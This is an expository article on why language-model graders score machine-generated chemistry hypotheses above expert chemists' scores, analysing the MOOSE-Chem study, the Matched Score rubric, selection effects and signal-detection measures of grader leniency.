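# When AI graders score AI-generated science higher than experts do: lenient explanation or genuine relatedness

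## How an AI grader compares an output with a reference, and what a high score can mean

Language models now write scientific hypotheses, forecasts of research findings and reviews of papers. Researchers often use a second language model to grade these outputs. The grader compares each output with a known answer, called the reference, and scores how closely the two agree. For a hypothesis, the reference is usually the hypothesis of a published paper. In a rediscovery benchmark, the system being tested receives the background to such a paper but not the paper itself, and the grader checks whether the system arrived at the same idea.

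In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that their AI grader usually scored chemistry hypotheses one to two points higher (out of five) than chemists did, because it could usually find a way to explain how an output related to the reference. The remedy for such a gap depends on whether it comes from a lenient grader, a real relation that experts discount, or the way the researchers set up the comparison.

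### Why researchers grade against a published answer

Experiments test hypotheses directly, but they cost money, and an AI system can generate hypotheses much faster than a laboratory can check them. Experts can judge the hypotheses instead, but they are scarce and specialised. Yang and colleagues, who used 51 test papers across organic, polymer, inorganic and analytical chemistry, warn that chemists may be unable to judge a hypothesis reliably if it is slightly outside their usual topic, and that even specialists may misjudge one within their specialty.

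A reference makes grading easier. For example, one reference paper proposes a nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode for adding deuterium to ring-shaped organic molecules. To grade an attempt at rediscovering this idea, a grader only needs to check whether both texts propose the electrode for the same purpose, not whether it will work.

A language model often does the comparing. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that evaluation of machine-generated hypotheses relies mainly on such graders or on manual checks by experts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, describes a move toward scoring ideas against documented human discoveries, and treats the scores as genuine but retrospective evidence. An idea that is better than the published one but different from it scores nothing. Yang and colleagues state that a score of 0 or 1 does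 not mean a hypothesis is bad, and that only laboratory work can settle whether it is. The grader's task is to judge resemblance rather than merit, although an expert comparing the same two texts may find merit hard to ignore.

### One grading call, step by step

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the inputs and output of a grading call. The inputs are the item being evaluated, the criteria, the type of comparison and, optionally, a reference. The output is a result, such as a score or a label, and sometimes an explanation or feedback.

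In *Reconstruction*, for example, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the bibliographies of 643 papers, keeping only references that predated each paper, and asked each model for five hypotheses per paper. For each hypothesis, the AI grader received its title and summary, with the title and abstract of the withheld paper as the reference. The rubric was to accept hypotheses that described "the same core research idea" and reject those that were unrelated, too generic, only loosely related or about a different question. The grader returned a true-or-false verdict and one or two sentences of rationale. A model's match rate is the share of its hypotheses that the grader accepted.

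Two examples mark the ends of the range. One withheld paper measured how many bits of its training data a language model can memorise per parameter. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had proposed training models on random sequences, which can only be memorised, and counting the bits they store. Every grader accepted this proposal. Another paper traced how a magnon condensate, a collective quantum state in a magnet, acquires a single phase. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had proposed letting two such condensates overlap and looking for interference, which all the graders rejected because it involved the same physical system but addressed a different question. Most of the difficulty is with proposals between these extremes, because the rubric cannot specify how similar two ideas must be to count as "the same idea" rather than "loosely related".

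Other rubrics use a graded scale instead of a yes or no. Yang and colleagues' Matched Score runs from 0 to 5, depending on how many of the reference's key points an output covers and uses in a similar way.

Both of these are forms of absolute scoring, in which the grader sees one output at a time and places it on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one, or the one closer to the reference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) tested both protocols and found the pairwise question much better conditioned than a request for a score. It also found that pairwise comparison introduced position bias, which gave the output shown first an average advantage of 8.6 points. Chen and colleagues also use pairwise votes, in a tournament that selects promising hypotheses before the final grading, and they present each pair in both orders to counter this bias.

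Pairwise comparison shows which of two outputs is closer to the reference, but not whether it is close enough, and the winner may still look nothing like the reference. Claiming that a system rediscovered a finding requires an absolute judgment of whether its output matches the reference, and the grader can be lenient in that judgment.

### Three readings of a score above the experts'

On the first reading, the grader accepts weak links, so it should also find links where none exist. Researchers can check this with a wrong-reference control, which scores an output against a different paper's reference. A lenient grader will still give these mismatched pairs respectable scores, and experts who read its explanations should find many of them strained.

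On the second reading, the links between the hypothesis and the reference are real. The experts see them too, but they score the hypothesis lower because it is vague, buried in detail or of little use to someone planning an experiment. The grader should then still give low scores when it compares a hypothesis with the wrong reference. The gap between the grader's scores and the experts' should close if the experts judge only shared content, or if someone rewrites the same hypothesis more clearly before they see it. If this reading is right, making the grader stricter would make it worse at judging how much the hypothesis shares with the reference.

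The third possibility is that the comparison itself creates the gap, most easily through selection. Every score contains some random error, and the highest scores tend to be those with errors that raised them. Suppose real relatedness and the grader's random error vary equally across outputs and both follow a normal curve. An output that the grader scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point above average in relatedness, and random error accounts for the other point. An unbiased expert would, on average, score it a point lower than the grader did. In the chemistry study, the experts scored only outputs that the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had already rated highest, so selection could have contributed to the gap. If selection is the explanation, the gap should shrink on a random sample of outputs and change sign among the outputs that the grader scored lowest.

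Differences in procedure can also make comparisons between AI and human scores unreliable. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a standard collection of human ratings of text summaries. The original raters saw five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies had language models score the summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, but still compared the results with the human ratings.

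These explanations are compatible, and a gap of 1.5 points could come partly from each. Selection can produce a gap from random error alone, but leniency is a systematic error, so averaging repeated grades of the same outputs will not remove it.

### True match rate, false match rate and the criterion

To make "lenient" precise, treat each comparison as a yes-or-no decision. (A graded scale becomes one through a cut-off, such as a Matched Score of at least 3.) There are four possible outcomes:

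| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output really matches the reference | true match | missed match |
| Output does not match | false match | correct rejection |

The true match rate (sensitivity) is the share of the top row that the grader accepts, and the false match rate (one minus specificity) is the share of the bottom row that it accepts.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the items each answer contained were known. As the grader, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 0.1% of the items that were present and accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. Its totals had a correlation of 0.921 with the true totals but were 0.46 items too high on average. The correlation does not reveal that almost all of the grader's errors raised the score.

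Zhu could fill in the table only because the right answers were known. Without labels, nobody can tell the rows apart, and the usual substitutes do not help. One standard measure of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 for perfect ones. Labeling is harder for scientific hypotheses, because the experts best placed to decide what counts as a real match are the ones whose disagreement with the grader needs explaining. A wrong-reference control is appealing partly because the correct verdict is nearly always "no match", so no expert has to supply it.

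A high false match rate has two possible causes. The grader may be bad at telling matches from non-matches, or it may tell them apart well and demand little evidence before it accepts. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each comparison produces some amount of evidence for a match, that this evidence follows one normal curve for non-matches and another, further to the right, for real matches, and that the grader accepts whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

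$$d' = z(\text{true match rate}) - z(\text{false match rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,z(\text{true match rate}) + z(\text{false match rate})\,\big]$$

Here $z$ turns a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion below it, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) \approx 1.64$. A criterion of zero means the grader misses real matches as often as it accepts false ones. A negative criterion means the grader is lenient.

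Take a grader with a true match rate of 0.95 and a false match rate of 0.40. The two $z$ values are 1.64 and −0.25, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.90 and a $c$ of about −0.70. A second grader has rates of 0.80 and 0.145, with $z$ values of 0.84 and −1.06. Its $d'$ is also 1.90, but its $c$ is about +0.11. The two graders tell matches from non-matches equally well, and the first is simply more lenient. Someone who looked only at real matches would prefer the first grader, and someone who looked only at false matches would prefer the second. (The equivalence leans on the assumption that both curves have the same width. If they don't, moving the threshold alone will change the computed $d'$ somewhat.)

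*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to AI graders that check answers about images without a reference. In real models, higher discriminability does not always come with a stricter criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), a test on trivia questions, the open model Mistral had higher discriminability than Llama-3-Instruct (1.97 against 1.39) but also a more lenient criterion (−2.69 against −2.40), so it needed a different threshold rather than more ability. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among graders of 2026. Accuracy across 60 grading designs averaged 96.5%, with a minimum of 92.7%, but on items where the response nearly agreed with the right answer, the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for another.

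### Rankings and absolute claims

Now give the two graders from the worked example 1,000 generated hypotheses, of which 200 really match their references. The lenient grader accepts 190 of those 200, along with 320 of the 800 that do not match. That makes 510, and a paper that reports the raw figure will announce that the system rediscovered half the hypotheses. The stricter grader accepts 160 and 116, or 276 in all. Both figures are too high, and the first is more than double the truth. In general, if a share $p$ of the outputs are real matches, the share that the grader reports is

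$$p \times \text{true match rate} + (1 - p) \times \text{false match rate}$$

When real matches are rare, the second term accounts for most of the reported match rate. Real matches do seem to be rare in rediscovery, since the best single model in Chen and colleagues' study averaged a match rate of 13.3%. A grader with a false match rate of 0.10 would report 10% for a system that had rediscovered nothing. Chen and colleagues have not yet compared their graders with human judges, and they note that Claude and GPT models accepted matches more readily than Kimi and GLM models did. Their ranking of the seven systems is therefore easier to trust than the 13.3% figure.

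Leniency distorts the ranking of systems less than their scores, because leniency that is the same for every system raises all their scores. Under the lenient grader, a system with 10% real matches gets a reported rate of 45.5%, and one with 20% gets 51%. The better system still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, and the reported rates no longer show that it has twice as many real matches. Similarly, adding 1.5 points to every graded score leaves the order unchanged but makes many more outputs meet a fixed threshold such as "at least 3 out of 5".

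In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), six AI graders compared answers to German law exams with expert reference solutions. The other five graders' rankings of the 12 competing systems each correlated with the main grader's at 0.92 to 0.97. However, the share of answers that passed the fixed mark of 50 out of 100 depended on how strict each grader was. Subtracting the average difference between each grader's scores and those of human reviewers largely restored the pass rate.

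Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared absolute with pairwise scoring on 232 conference submissions, without a reference. Absolute scores and ratings built from pairwise wins agreed about equally well with human reviewers' ranking of the papers (rank correlations of 0.422 and 0.410). But the absolute scores ran 2.13 points too high on a ten-point scale. At the acceptance threshold, absolute scoring identified only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below it, compared with 66.4% for the pairwise ratings. In a larger run on 11,513 submissions, Huang and Zhou moved each method's threshold so that it rejected the true share of papers. Absolute scoring then did slightly better than pairwise, so its earlier failure came from inflated scores rather than from how it ranked the papers.

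Rankings are safe only within limits. On a bounded scale, inflated scores can tie at the maximum. In the same study, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest absolute score, so ranking by that score could not pick out the best twenty. Even when the ranking holds, the gaps between scores are accurate only if the inflation is constant. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a grader and a human rater largely agreed on the ranking of code samples (a correlation of 0.77, on only 20 pairs), but the gap between raw and improved code was 2.8 times as large in the grader's scores as in the human's. If the grader is more lenient toward one system than another, the order can also be wrong. Suppose a system with 10% real matches writes looser hypotheses, which raise its false match rate from 0.40 to 0.50. Its reported rate is then 54.5%, higher than the 51% for the system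 with 20% real matches. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data, after a correction that assumed the same grader errors for both models.

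## The chemistry study that reported the gap

In a paper that first appeared in October 2024, Yang and colleagues set out to learn whether a language model could start from a research question in chemistry and arrive at a hypothesis worthy of *Nature* or *Science*. They used an AI grader because they needed an inexpensive way to score thousands of attempts, and their comparison of it with human chemists takes up only two short appendices. But tables elsewhere in the paper contain enough numbers to work out how large the gap was and how much of it the study's design could have produced.

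### The papers and the system

Chemistry PhD students chose 51 papers that went online in 2024. Of these, 27 appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, 20 in *Nature*'s sister journals and 4 in other top journals. The students split each paper into a research question, a short survey of existing methods, a hypothesis and its inspirations. An inspiration is a piece of existing knowledge that nobody had yet connected to the question. The paper on adding deuterium to ring-shaped molecules has three: ruthenium as a catalyst, a nitrogen-doped electrode, and heavy water (D₂O) as the solution. Its hypothesis combines them with existing electrochemical methods.

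The system, also named MOOSE-Chem, runs on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before any of the 51 papers came out. GPT-4o reads the titles and abstracts of chemistry papers in batches of 15 and picks three from each batch as possible inspirations. It combines an inspiration with the research question in several ways, criticises and revises each version, and merges the versions into one hypothesis. It then rates the hypotheses for validity, novelty, significance and potential. The best 15 go into another round, where each can gain another inspiration. The system runs three rounds by default.

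Yang and colleagues ran the system in two settings. In the easier one, they gave it only the correct inspiration papers. In the realistic one, which imitates a chemist using the system as an assistant, it had to find the inspirations among 300 papers and could keep only 12. Around 120 of the 300 had inspired at least one of the 51 hypotheses, so the library was more favorable than a random one. In a separate test of this selection step, the system kept 83.7% of the correct inspirations.

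GPT-4o then scored the hypotheses against the withheld ones. Two chemistry PhD students also scored a small share of the hypotheses GPT-4o had scored. For each paper, they saw the two it had scored highest in the easier setting and the four it had scored highest in the realistic setting.

### The Matched Score and its prompt

The grader and the chemists both used the Matched Score, which has six levels:

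| Score | What the hypothesis does with the key points of the reference |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Covers all of them (or at least three) and uses them similarly; its additions have no apparent flaws |
| 4 | Covers all of them (or at least three) and uses them similarly, but its additions have apparent flaws |
| 3 | Covers two and uses them similarly, but does not cover all |
| 2 | Covers one and uses it similarly, but does not cover all |
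| 1 | Covers at least one, but uses it differently |
| 0 | Covers none |

The steps on the scoring scale are uneven. A hypothesis that uses two of a reference's three key points earns a 3. If the grader decides a vague phrase covers the remaining point, the score becomes 5, or 4 if the additions look flawed. When a reference has only two key points, the same decision raises the score from 2 to 4 or 5. One generous reading of a single phrase can therefore add one to three points, so a typical gap of one to two points does not require a grader that is generous about everything.

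The difference between a 4 and a 5 depends on whether the material the hypothesis adds to the reference contains chemical mistakes, not on resemblance. The grader is prompted to judge this from its own knowledge. A grader that matched hypotheses to references perfectly but was poor at spotting bad chemistry would give too many fives.

GPT-4o received the proposed hypothesis (introduced as the work of a PhD student), the reference, and a summary of the reference's key points. Its instructions were to focus on methodology, and they were permissive about what counts as covering a key point. A hypothesis could "integrate the key point implicitly" without naming it. The concept could be the same "(or very related)", as long as the hypothesis used it in a similar way and for a similar goal.

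These allowances are reasonable. Someone who writes "freeze-casting" where the paper has "directional freezing" has had much the same idea, and a grader that required the same words would miss it. But the prompt doesn't limit how loosely "implicitly" and "very related" can be read, so some of GPT-4o's leniency may come from following its instructions. Yang and colleagues print this prompt in full but not the chemists' instructions, so a reader cannot tell whether the chemists worked with the same allowances.

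### How far the graders and the chemists disagreed

To check that their results did not depend on GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro grade the same hypotheses with the same prompt. For each paper they report the best score that any of its hypotheses received. Averaging over the 51 papers gives these means (the experts' best score comes only from the hypotheses they saw):

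| Setting | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct inspirations and a survey supplied | 4.06 | 4.41 | 3.86 | 3.39 |
| Realistic | 4.02 | 4.47 | 3.69 | 2.06 |

All three graders scored above the experts in both settings. GPT-4o scored 0.67 points above them in the easier setting and 1.96 in the realistic one, so "one to two points" is an average over quite different situations. When the system had to find its own inspirations, the experts' mean fell by 1.33 points, more than a third, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.04 and Claude's rose slightly. A reader who had only the graders' best scores would conclude that having to search for inspirations barely affected the system's performance.

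GPT-4o both wrote and graded these hypotheses, and it may have favoured its own style. But Claude gave them even higher scores, so that favouritism can't be the main reason the AI graders gave higher scores than the chemists did.

In the easier setting, more than half of the gap comes from the rule about flawed additions. GPT-4o gave 28 papers a best score of 5 and one a 4, while the experts gave nine a 5 and twelve a 4. Both scores mean that the hypothesis covers everything required, and counting them as the same score shrinks the gap from 0.67 points to 0.29. GPT-4o and the chemists therefore agreed more than the raw means suggest on whether the hypotheses resembled the references, and less on whether the extra chemistry was sound. The same calculation is impossible for the realistic setting because the paper does not break down GPT-4o's best scores there. Merging fours and fives could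 not remove most of that gap, however, because it would lower GPT-4o's mean by at most one point.

Yang and colleagues also compared 392 pairs of individual scores. GPT-4o and the experts gave the same score in 34.5% of pairs and were within one point of each other in 54.2%. They describe this as medium to high consistency, which seems too generous because almost half the pairs differed by at least two points on a scale with only six levels.

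For comparison, a third chemist checked a random sample of 48 of the first two chemists' ratings. The experts agreed exactly in 43.8% of these pairs and within one point in 85.4%. With so few pairs, the difference in exact agreement (43.8% against 34.5%) could easily be chance. But experts were two or more points apart in only about 15% of pairs, compared with about 46% for GPT-4o and the experts, and that difference would be hard to explain by chance. However, the word "checked" suggests that the third chemist could see the existing ratings. People who review a score tend to stay near it, so two chemists working independently might have agreed less often.

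These percentages show how often two scores were close, not which was higher, and the paper reports no average signed difference for the 392 pairs. Yang and colleagues give the direction in the text, where they attribute the AI grader's higher scores to GPT-4o's explanations. They add that such an explanation "usually is not wrong", but that the experts might find the hypothesis not clear enough to convey the innovation to a scientist who wanted advice.

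This favours the view that the links are real and the experts discount them, but it is only an impression. The paper does not report how many of GPT-4o's explanations anyone examined or how many proved correct, and the phrase about what the experts "might find" reads like a guess at their reasons. The rubric has no level for clarity, so if the chemists did deduct points for it, they were using a criterion that the grader did not have.

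### What the three graders agreed on

Yang and colleagues also used the three graders to compare MOOSE-Chem with two cut-down versions of itself and three earlier systems: MOOSE, a predecessor for social science; SciMON, which looks for inspirations among closely related papers; and a biomedical method by Qi and colleagues. Each cell gives the mean best score, then the mean average score over all of a paper's hypotheses:

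| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOOSE-Chem | 4.02 / 2.56 | 4.47 / 3.70 | 3.69 / 2.44 |
| Only one inspiration step | 3.77 / 2.73 | 4.22 / 3.59 | 3.59 / 2.53 |
| One step, no varied versions | 2.86 / 2.58 | 3.94 / 3.61 | 2.90 / 2.63 |
| MOOSE | 2.88 / 2.46 | 3.90 / 3.56 | 3.04 / 2.69 |
| SciMON | 2.55 / 2.28 | 3.82 / 3.53 | 2.98 / 2.62 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 2.69 / 2.36 | 3.43 / 3.09 | 2.22 / 1.85 |

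By best score, MOOSE-Chem ranks first and the version with one inspiration step ranks second under every grader. MOOSE-Chem's lead over MOOSE varies widely, from 1.14 points under GPT-4o to 0.65 under Gemini and 0.57 under Claude. By average score, even the ranking varies, with MOOSE-Chem first of the six under Claude, third under GPT-4o and fifth under Gemini.

Yang and colleagues attribute low averages to the step that produces varied versions, because it forces the system to write hypotheses unlike its earlier ones, and many of the new ones make little sense. That is plausible, but it also means that ranking by the best score favors variety. The best of many varied attempts will usually beat the best of a few similar ones, even when the typical attempt is no better. Three graders can agree on such a ranking because the best score is used for all three.

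The AI graders' scores also differ on whether the survey of existing methods helps. The paper concludes that it does, based on GPT-4o's scores in the easier setting, where the mean best score is 4.06 with the survey and 3.92 without it. Claude's mean is lower with the survey (4.41) than without it (4.59), and Gemini's is almost the same (3.86 and 3.84). The experts scored only the hypotheses written with the survey, so nobody can say which grader is right.

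### How choosing the best hypotheses creates a gap

Selection would have produced some gap here even if GPT-4o's scores had been unbiased on average, and the size of the effect is easy to derive.

Suppose that the real relatedness of a paper's hypotheses follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, and that the grader adds an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_E$. The grader's scores then have standard deviation $\sigma_G = \sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$. Now take the highest of $n$ scores. On average it lies $\sigma_G\, m_n$ above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal curve. Of any distance above the mean, error accounts on average for the share $\sigma_E^2/\sigma_G^2$, which is its share of the variance. Multiplying the two gives the expected inflation of the winning score:

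$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_G^2} \times \sigma_G\, m_n = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_G}\, m_n$$

With both standard deviations equal to 1 and $n = 10$, $m_n$ is about 1.54 and $\sigma_G$ about 1.41, so the inflation is about 1.1 points. Choosing from more hypotheses increases the inflation. In one run with the 300-paper corpus, GPT-4o gave 1,208 hypotheses scores from 0 to 5, or about 24 hypotheses per paper. With $n = 24$, the inflation would be about 1.4 points.

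The same effect lowers the agreement between GPT-4o and the experts without lowering the agreement among experts. GPT-4o's errors helped to decide which hypotheses entered the sample, and the chemists' errors did not. So the contrast between 54.2% and 85.4% is also partly a product of the design. (Letting each expert score count only if it is the best of two or four works in the other direction, because it raises the experts' means a little.)

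The standard deviations of 1 are invented, and nobody graded the same hypotheses repeatedly to measure the real error. But the published means limit how much selection can inflate the best score. The quantity $\sigma_G\, m_n$ is the distance between the best score and the average score, and the paper gives both. In the realistic setting, GPT-4o's best score averaged 4.02 and its average score 2.56, which are 1.46 points apart. If error makes up half of the variance, selection inflates the best score by 0.73 points. If GPT-4o's scores are pure noise, selection inflates it by the full 1.46 points, which is still less than the gap of 1.96.

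Selection cannot explain the whole gap, because at least half a point remains even on the unrealistic assumption that GPT-4o's scores contain no information. GPT-4o gave the average hypothesis a score of 2.56, while the experts gave the best of its four favourites only 2.06. Unless GPT-4o chooses worse than chance, its favourites should be at least as good as the average hypothesis, so it must have been scoring systematically higher than the chemists. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the experts' mean is only about 0.15 points.

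In the easier setting, however, selection might explain the whole gap. GPT-4o's best score there averaged 4.06, which is 1.3 points above its average score of about 2.7. If noise made up half the variance in an unbiased grader's scores, that grader would outscore the experts by about 0.67 points, which equals the reported gap.

The calculation cannot show whether the systematic part of the gap comes from leniency, from experts discounting real links, or from chemists applying a stricter scale than the one in the prompt. Expert scores for a random sample of hypotheses would not have shown this either.

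### Four hypotheses that the experts explained

The paper prints four generated hypotheses, each with an expert's score and reasoning. Only these examples directly show how the chemists applied the scale, and in one of them the chemist appears to grade much like GPT-4o.

The reference in that case is a flexible gel that turns a difference in temperature into electricity. Its inventors added guanidine sulfate to a polyvinyl alcohol hydrogel and froze it in one direction to create aligned channels. They expected the result to be strong and to reach more than 8% of the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows. MOOSE-Chem had proposed a multi-layer hydrogel made from the same polymer by freeze-casting and "salting-out", with ions chosen using the Hofmeister series, which ranks ions by how strongly they drive proteins and similar large molecules out of solution. It suggested magnesium and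 lithium but did not mention guanidine or sulfate.

The expert gave the hypothesis a 4. Freeze-casting matched directional freezing, which few chemists would dispute. The expert also counted the guanidine sulfate as a match, reasoning that the hypothesis mentions the Hofmeister series and sulfate is an important member of it. The expert apparently deducted one point from 5 for the choice of magnesium and lithium, which the expert called problematic.

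The Hofmeister link has some basis. Sulfate is a classic salting-out ion, so a chemist who followed the hypothesis and worked through the series would probably try it early. But the series includes most common ions, so a hypothesis that points to the whole series would match a reference built on almost any salt. The hypothesis also has no match for the guanidine half of the compound, and it names the wrong ions.

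The score depends heavily on whether the grader accepts the Hofmeister link. Suppose the reference has two key points, the guanidine sulfate and the directional freezing. Without the link, the hypothesis covers one of them and gets a 2. If the choice of polymer counts as a third key point, it gets a 3. Accepting the link therefore raises the score by one or two points, about the difference that Yang and colleagues report between GPT-4o and the experts. In this case the chemist made the link. If GPT-4o had offered the same explanation and a chemist had rejected it, the case would have looked like a textbook example of a lenient grader.

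In the other three cases, each of which got a 3, the experts were stricter than the written scale. The deuterium hypothesis places ruthenium nanoparticles in nitrogen-doped graphene and uses heavy water as one of its deuterium sources. It includes all three of the reference's inspirations in some form. The expert counted the ruthenium and the heavy water but not the nitrogen doping, though they described its level as "highly suggestive". The expert also objected that the hypothesis does not explain how the ruthenium–deuterium species forms, although the reference does not either. A grader could reasonably have accepted nitrogen-doped graphene as a nitrogen-doped electrode and given a 4 or a 5.

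Another reference describes a rhodium-catalysed reaction that joins three components into a ring and uses the geometry of a chiral ligand to control which mirror image forms. The expert found that the generated hypothesis had the right metal, kind of ligand and mechanism of control, but did not rate it higher because it proposed mixed solvents, which the study had not used. The last case is a light-driven reaction of phosphorus ylides (reactive phosphorus–carbon compounds). The expert did not score this hypothesis higher because it proposed two wavelengths of light and a mixture of solvents, and the real experiment had used neither. The expert did note that the proposed mixture combined the two solvents that had worked best individually.

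Under the scale, additions lower the score only if they have apparent flaws, and then only by one point. Both experts treated departures from the published study as a reason to stay at 3. If they did the same for the other hypotheses, part of the gap comes from two different scoring rules, which would explain that part without leniency or a lack of clarity. Four cases are too few to estimate how large that part is, especially since the authors presumably chose them to illustrate the system's successes.

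MOOSE-Chem's hypotheses contain many details that the reference hypotheses lack. The deuterium one, for example, specifies the size of the nanoparticles, the thickness of a palladium membrane and "real-time machine learning-driven dynamic adjustments". GPT-4o seems to favor such detail. When it rated hypotheses for quality without seeing a reference, the published ones ranked on average 65% of the way down the list, below most of the generated ones. Yang and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the model ranks badly, that the generated hypotheses contain more detail or language praising their novelty, and that some of them really are better.

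The paper does not print GPT-4o's explanations or scores for these four cases, and the prompt calls only for a score. The claim that GPT-4o's explanations are usually right therefore has no examples in the paper that would let a reader see which links it drew and compare its reasoning with a chemist's. Yang and colleagues' code repository for the project links to result files from all the experiments, but its description does not mention explanations.

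### Later benchmarks that use the score

Later papers have adopted the Matched Score, some changing it more than others. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from several of the same researchers, extended the approach to 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, from cell biology to law. Its stricter prompt requires a hypothesis to use each key point "nearly identically" and drops the sentence that allowed implicit coverage. A hypothesis that scores 5 must contain no redundant or unhelpful additions, whereas the old scale ruled out only flawed ones. The prompt also instructs the grader not to be swayed by sophisticated methods. However, it defines "nearly identically" as using the same "(or very related)" concept in a very similar way, so it keeps the loosest phrase from the original prompt.

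The tightened wording may have had little effect. In the chemistry part of ResearchBench, GPT-4o's hypotheses averaged 53.0% of the maximum, or 2.65 out of 5, when it was given the correct inspirations, compared with about 2.7 in the older study. The two studies used different papers and generating procedures, so this is not a controlled test of the wording, but a much stricter grader would probably have produced a larger difference.

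ResearchBench gives credit for partial matches, so the 57.5% that its best model, Qwen Plus, scored across all disciplines is not the share of hypotheses it rediscovered. A model that covered exactly one key point of every reference hypothesis with multiple key points would score 40% without producing a complete hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues describe an expert validation in which five PhD students examined 62 of the papers to check whether the software had correctly extracted each paper's question, inspirations and hypothesis. The students found no major errors in 91.9% of cases. This result matters for the quality of the references, but the students did not score any generated hypotheses, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether its grader is lenient.

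The original wording was still in use in August 2026. In *MAIL*, Babaei, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a system that revises a hypothesis over several rounds as it retrieves newer literature. They tested it on the same 51 papers and on 50 more recent ones from *Nature* and *Science*. To grade key points, they used the Matched Score prompt almost word for word, including "implicitly" and "very related", and called the result MPOS. Their version asks GPT-4o to write a reason before the score, which can change the score. They also added a 1-to-5 score, MIOS, for whether the main ideas agree.

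On the original 51 papers, MAIL's mean MPOS was 2.38, compared with 2.14 for MOOSE-Chem. Babaei and colleagues sensibly treat these means as their primary results, but they also report the best of ten runs for each paper. Those best scores averaged 3.91 for MAIL and 3.56 for MOOSE-Chem. MAIL's average best score is 1.53 points above its mean, and if half of the variance is grading error, selection inflates the score by about 0.77 points.

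MOOSE-Chem's best score on these papers was 4.02 in the 2024 study and 3.56 here, with the same model as grader and nearly the same prompt. Some of that difference must come from the number and choice of hypotheses each team scored. A Matched Score from one paper is therefore not a safe baseline for another.

Babaei and colleagues had an organic chemist rate 25 hypotheses from each set of papers on seven criteria, such as plausibility, feasibility and novelty. The chemist did not know which system had written them. On the original papers, MAIL scored slightly higher than MOOSE-Chem, with 10.80 points out of 14 against 10.32. These ratings may support the claim that the hypotheses are good, but they do not test the matching score, because none of the criteria concerns resemblance to the reference.

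The paper includes one worked example with the grader's scores. The reference proposes an autonomous system, RoboChem, that combines continuous-flow reactors, real-time monitoring and Bayesian optimization (a statistical method for choosing the next experiment) to improve and scale up light-driven reactions. MAIL's first attempt was a continuous-flow reactor that uses both light and microwaves. GPT-4o gave it an MPOS of 0, which is supposed to mean that it covers no key point, although the reference also includes continuous flow. The second attempt added Bayesian optimization and scored 2. The third added real-time adjustment and a different type of flow reactor, and scored 4.

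The zero looks too harsh, so GPT-4o's errors do not all raise the score. With the 4, GPT-4o may have been right that the final hypothesis contains the key points about continuous-flow reactors and Bayesian optimization. But MAIL did not have to rediscover them, because the background survey it received at the start already recommends continuous-flow reactors for scaling up and describes Bayesian optimization as promising.

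## How an explanation can raise a score

Yang and colleagues linked GPT-4o's high scores to its ability to explain how a hypothesis related to the reference. This link has a plausible mechanism. Several later experiments bear on parts of that mechanism, but none tests all of it on scientific hypotheses.

### From two texts to one description

In the hydrogel case, the reference adds guanidine sulfate, while the generated hypothesis uses the Hofmeister series to choose its ions and suggests magnesium and lithium. The grader has to decide whether the hypothesis covers the key point about the salt. The two texts don't match word for word, so the grader looks for a description general enough to cover both, such as "uses ions that change how the polymer behaves in solution", and gives it as its reason. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token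 depends on those before it, so a score that follows a sentence linking the two texts will tend to agree with that sentence.

The task doesn't make the grader look as hard for differences as for links. The Matched Score counts the key points that a hypothesis covers, so a single link is enough for credit, and the grader can then stop looking. A difference, such as the missing guanidine, matters only if the grader decides that it breaks the link or is a flaw. A general enough description will also always fit both texts, since both are about ions in gels. The resulting explanation can be true but poor evidence of a match, because the same sentence would link the hypothesis to many other papers. That would fit Yang and colleagues' observation that the explanations were usually not wrong.

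People can go through the same steps, as the chemist who accepted the Hofmeister link apparently did. But a language model has been exposed to far more topics than any one chemist and can write a fluent explanation linking almost any two texts, so it should come up with a link more often.

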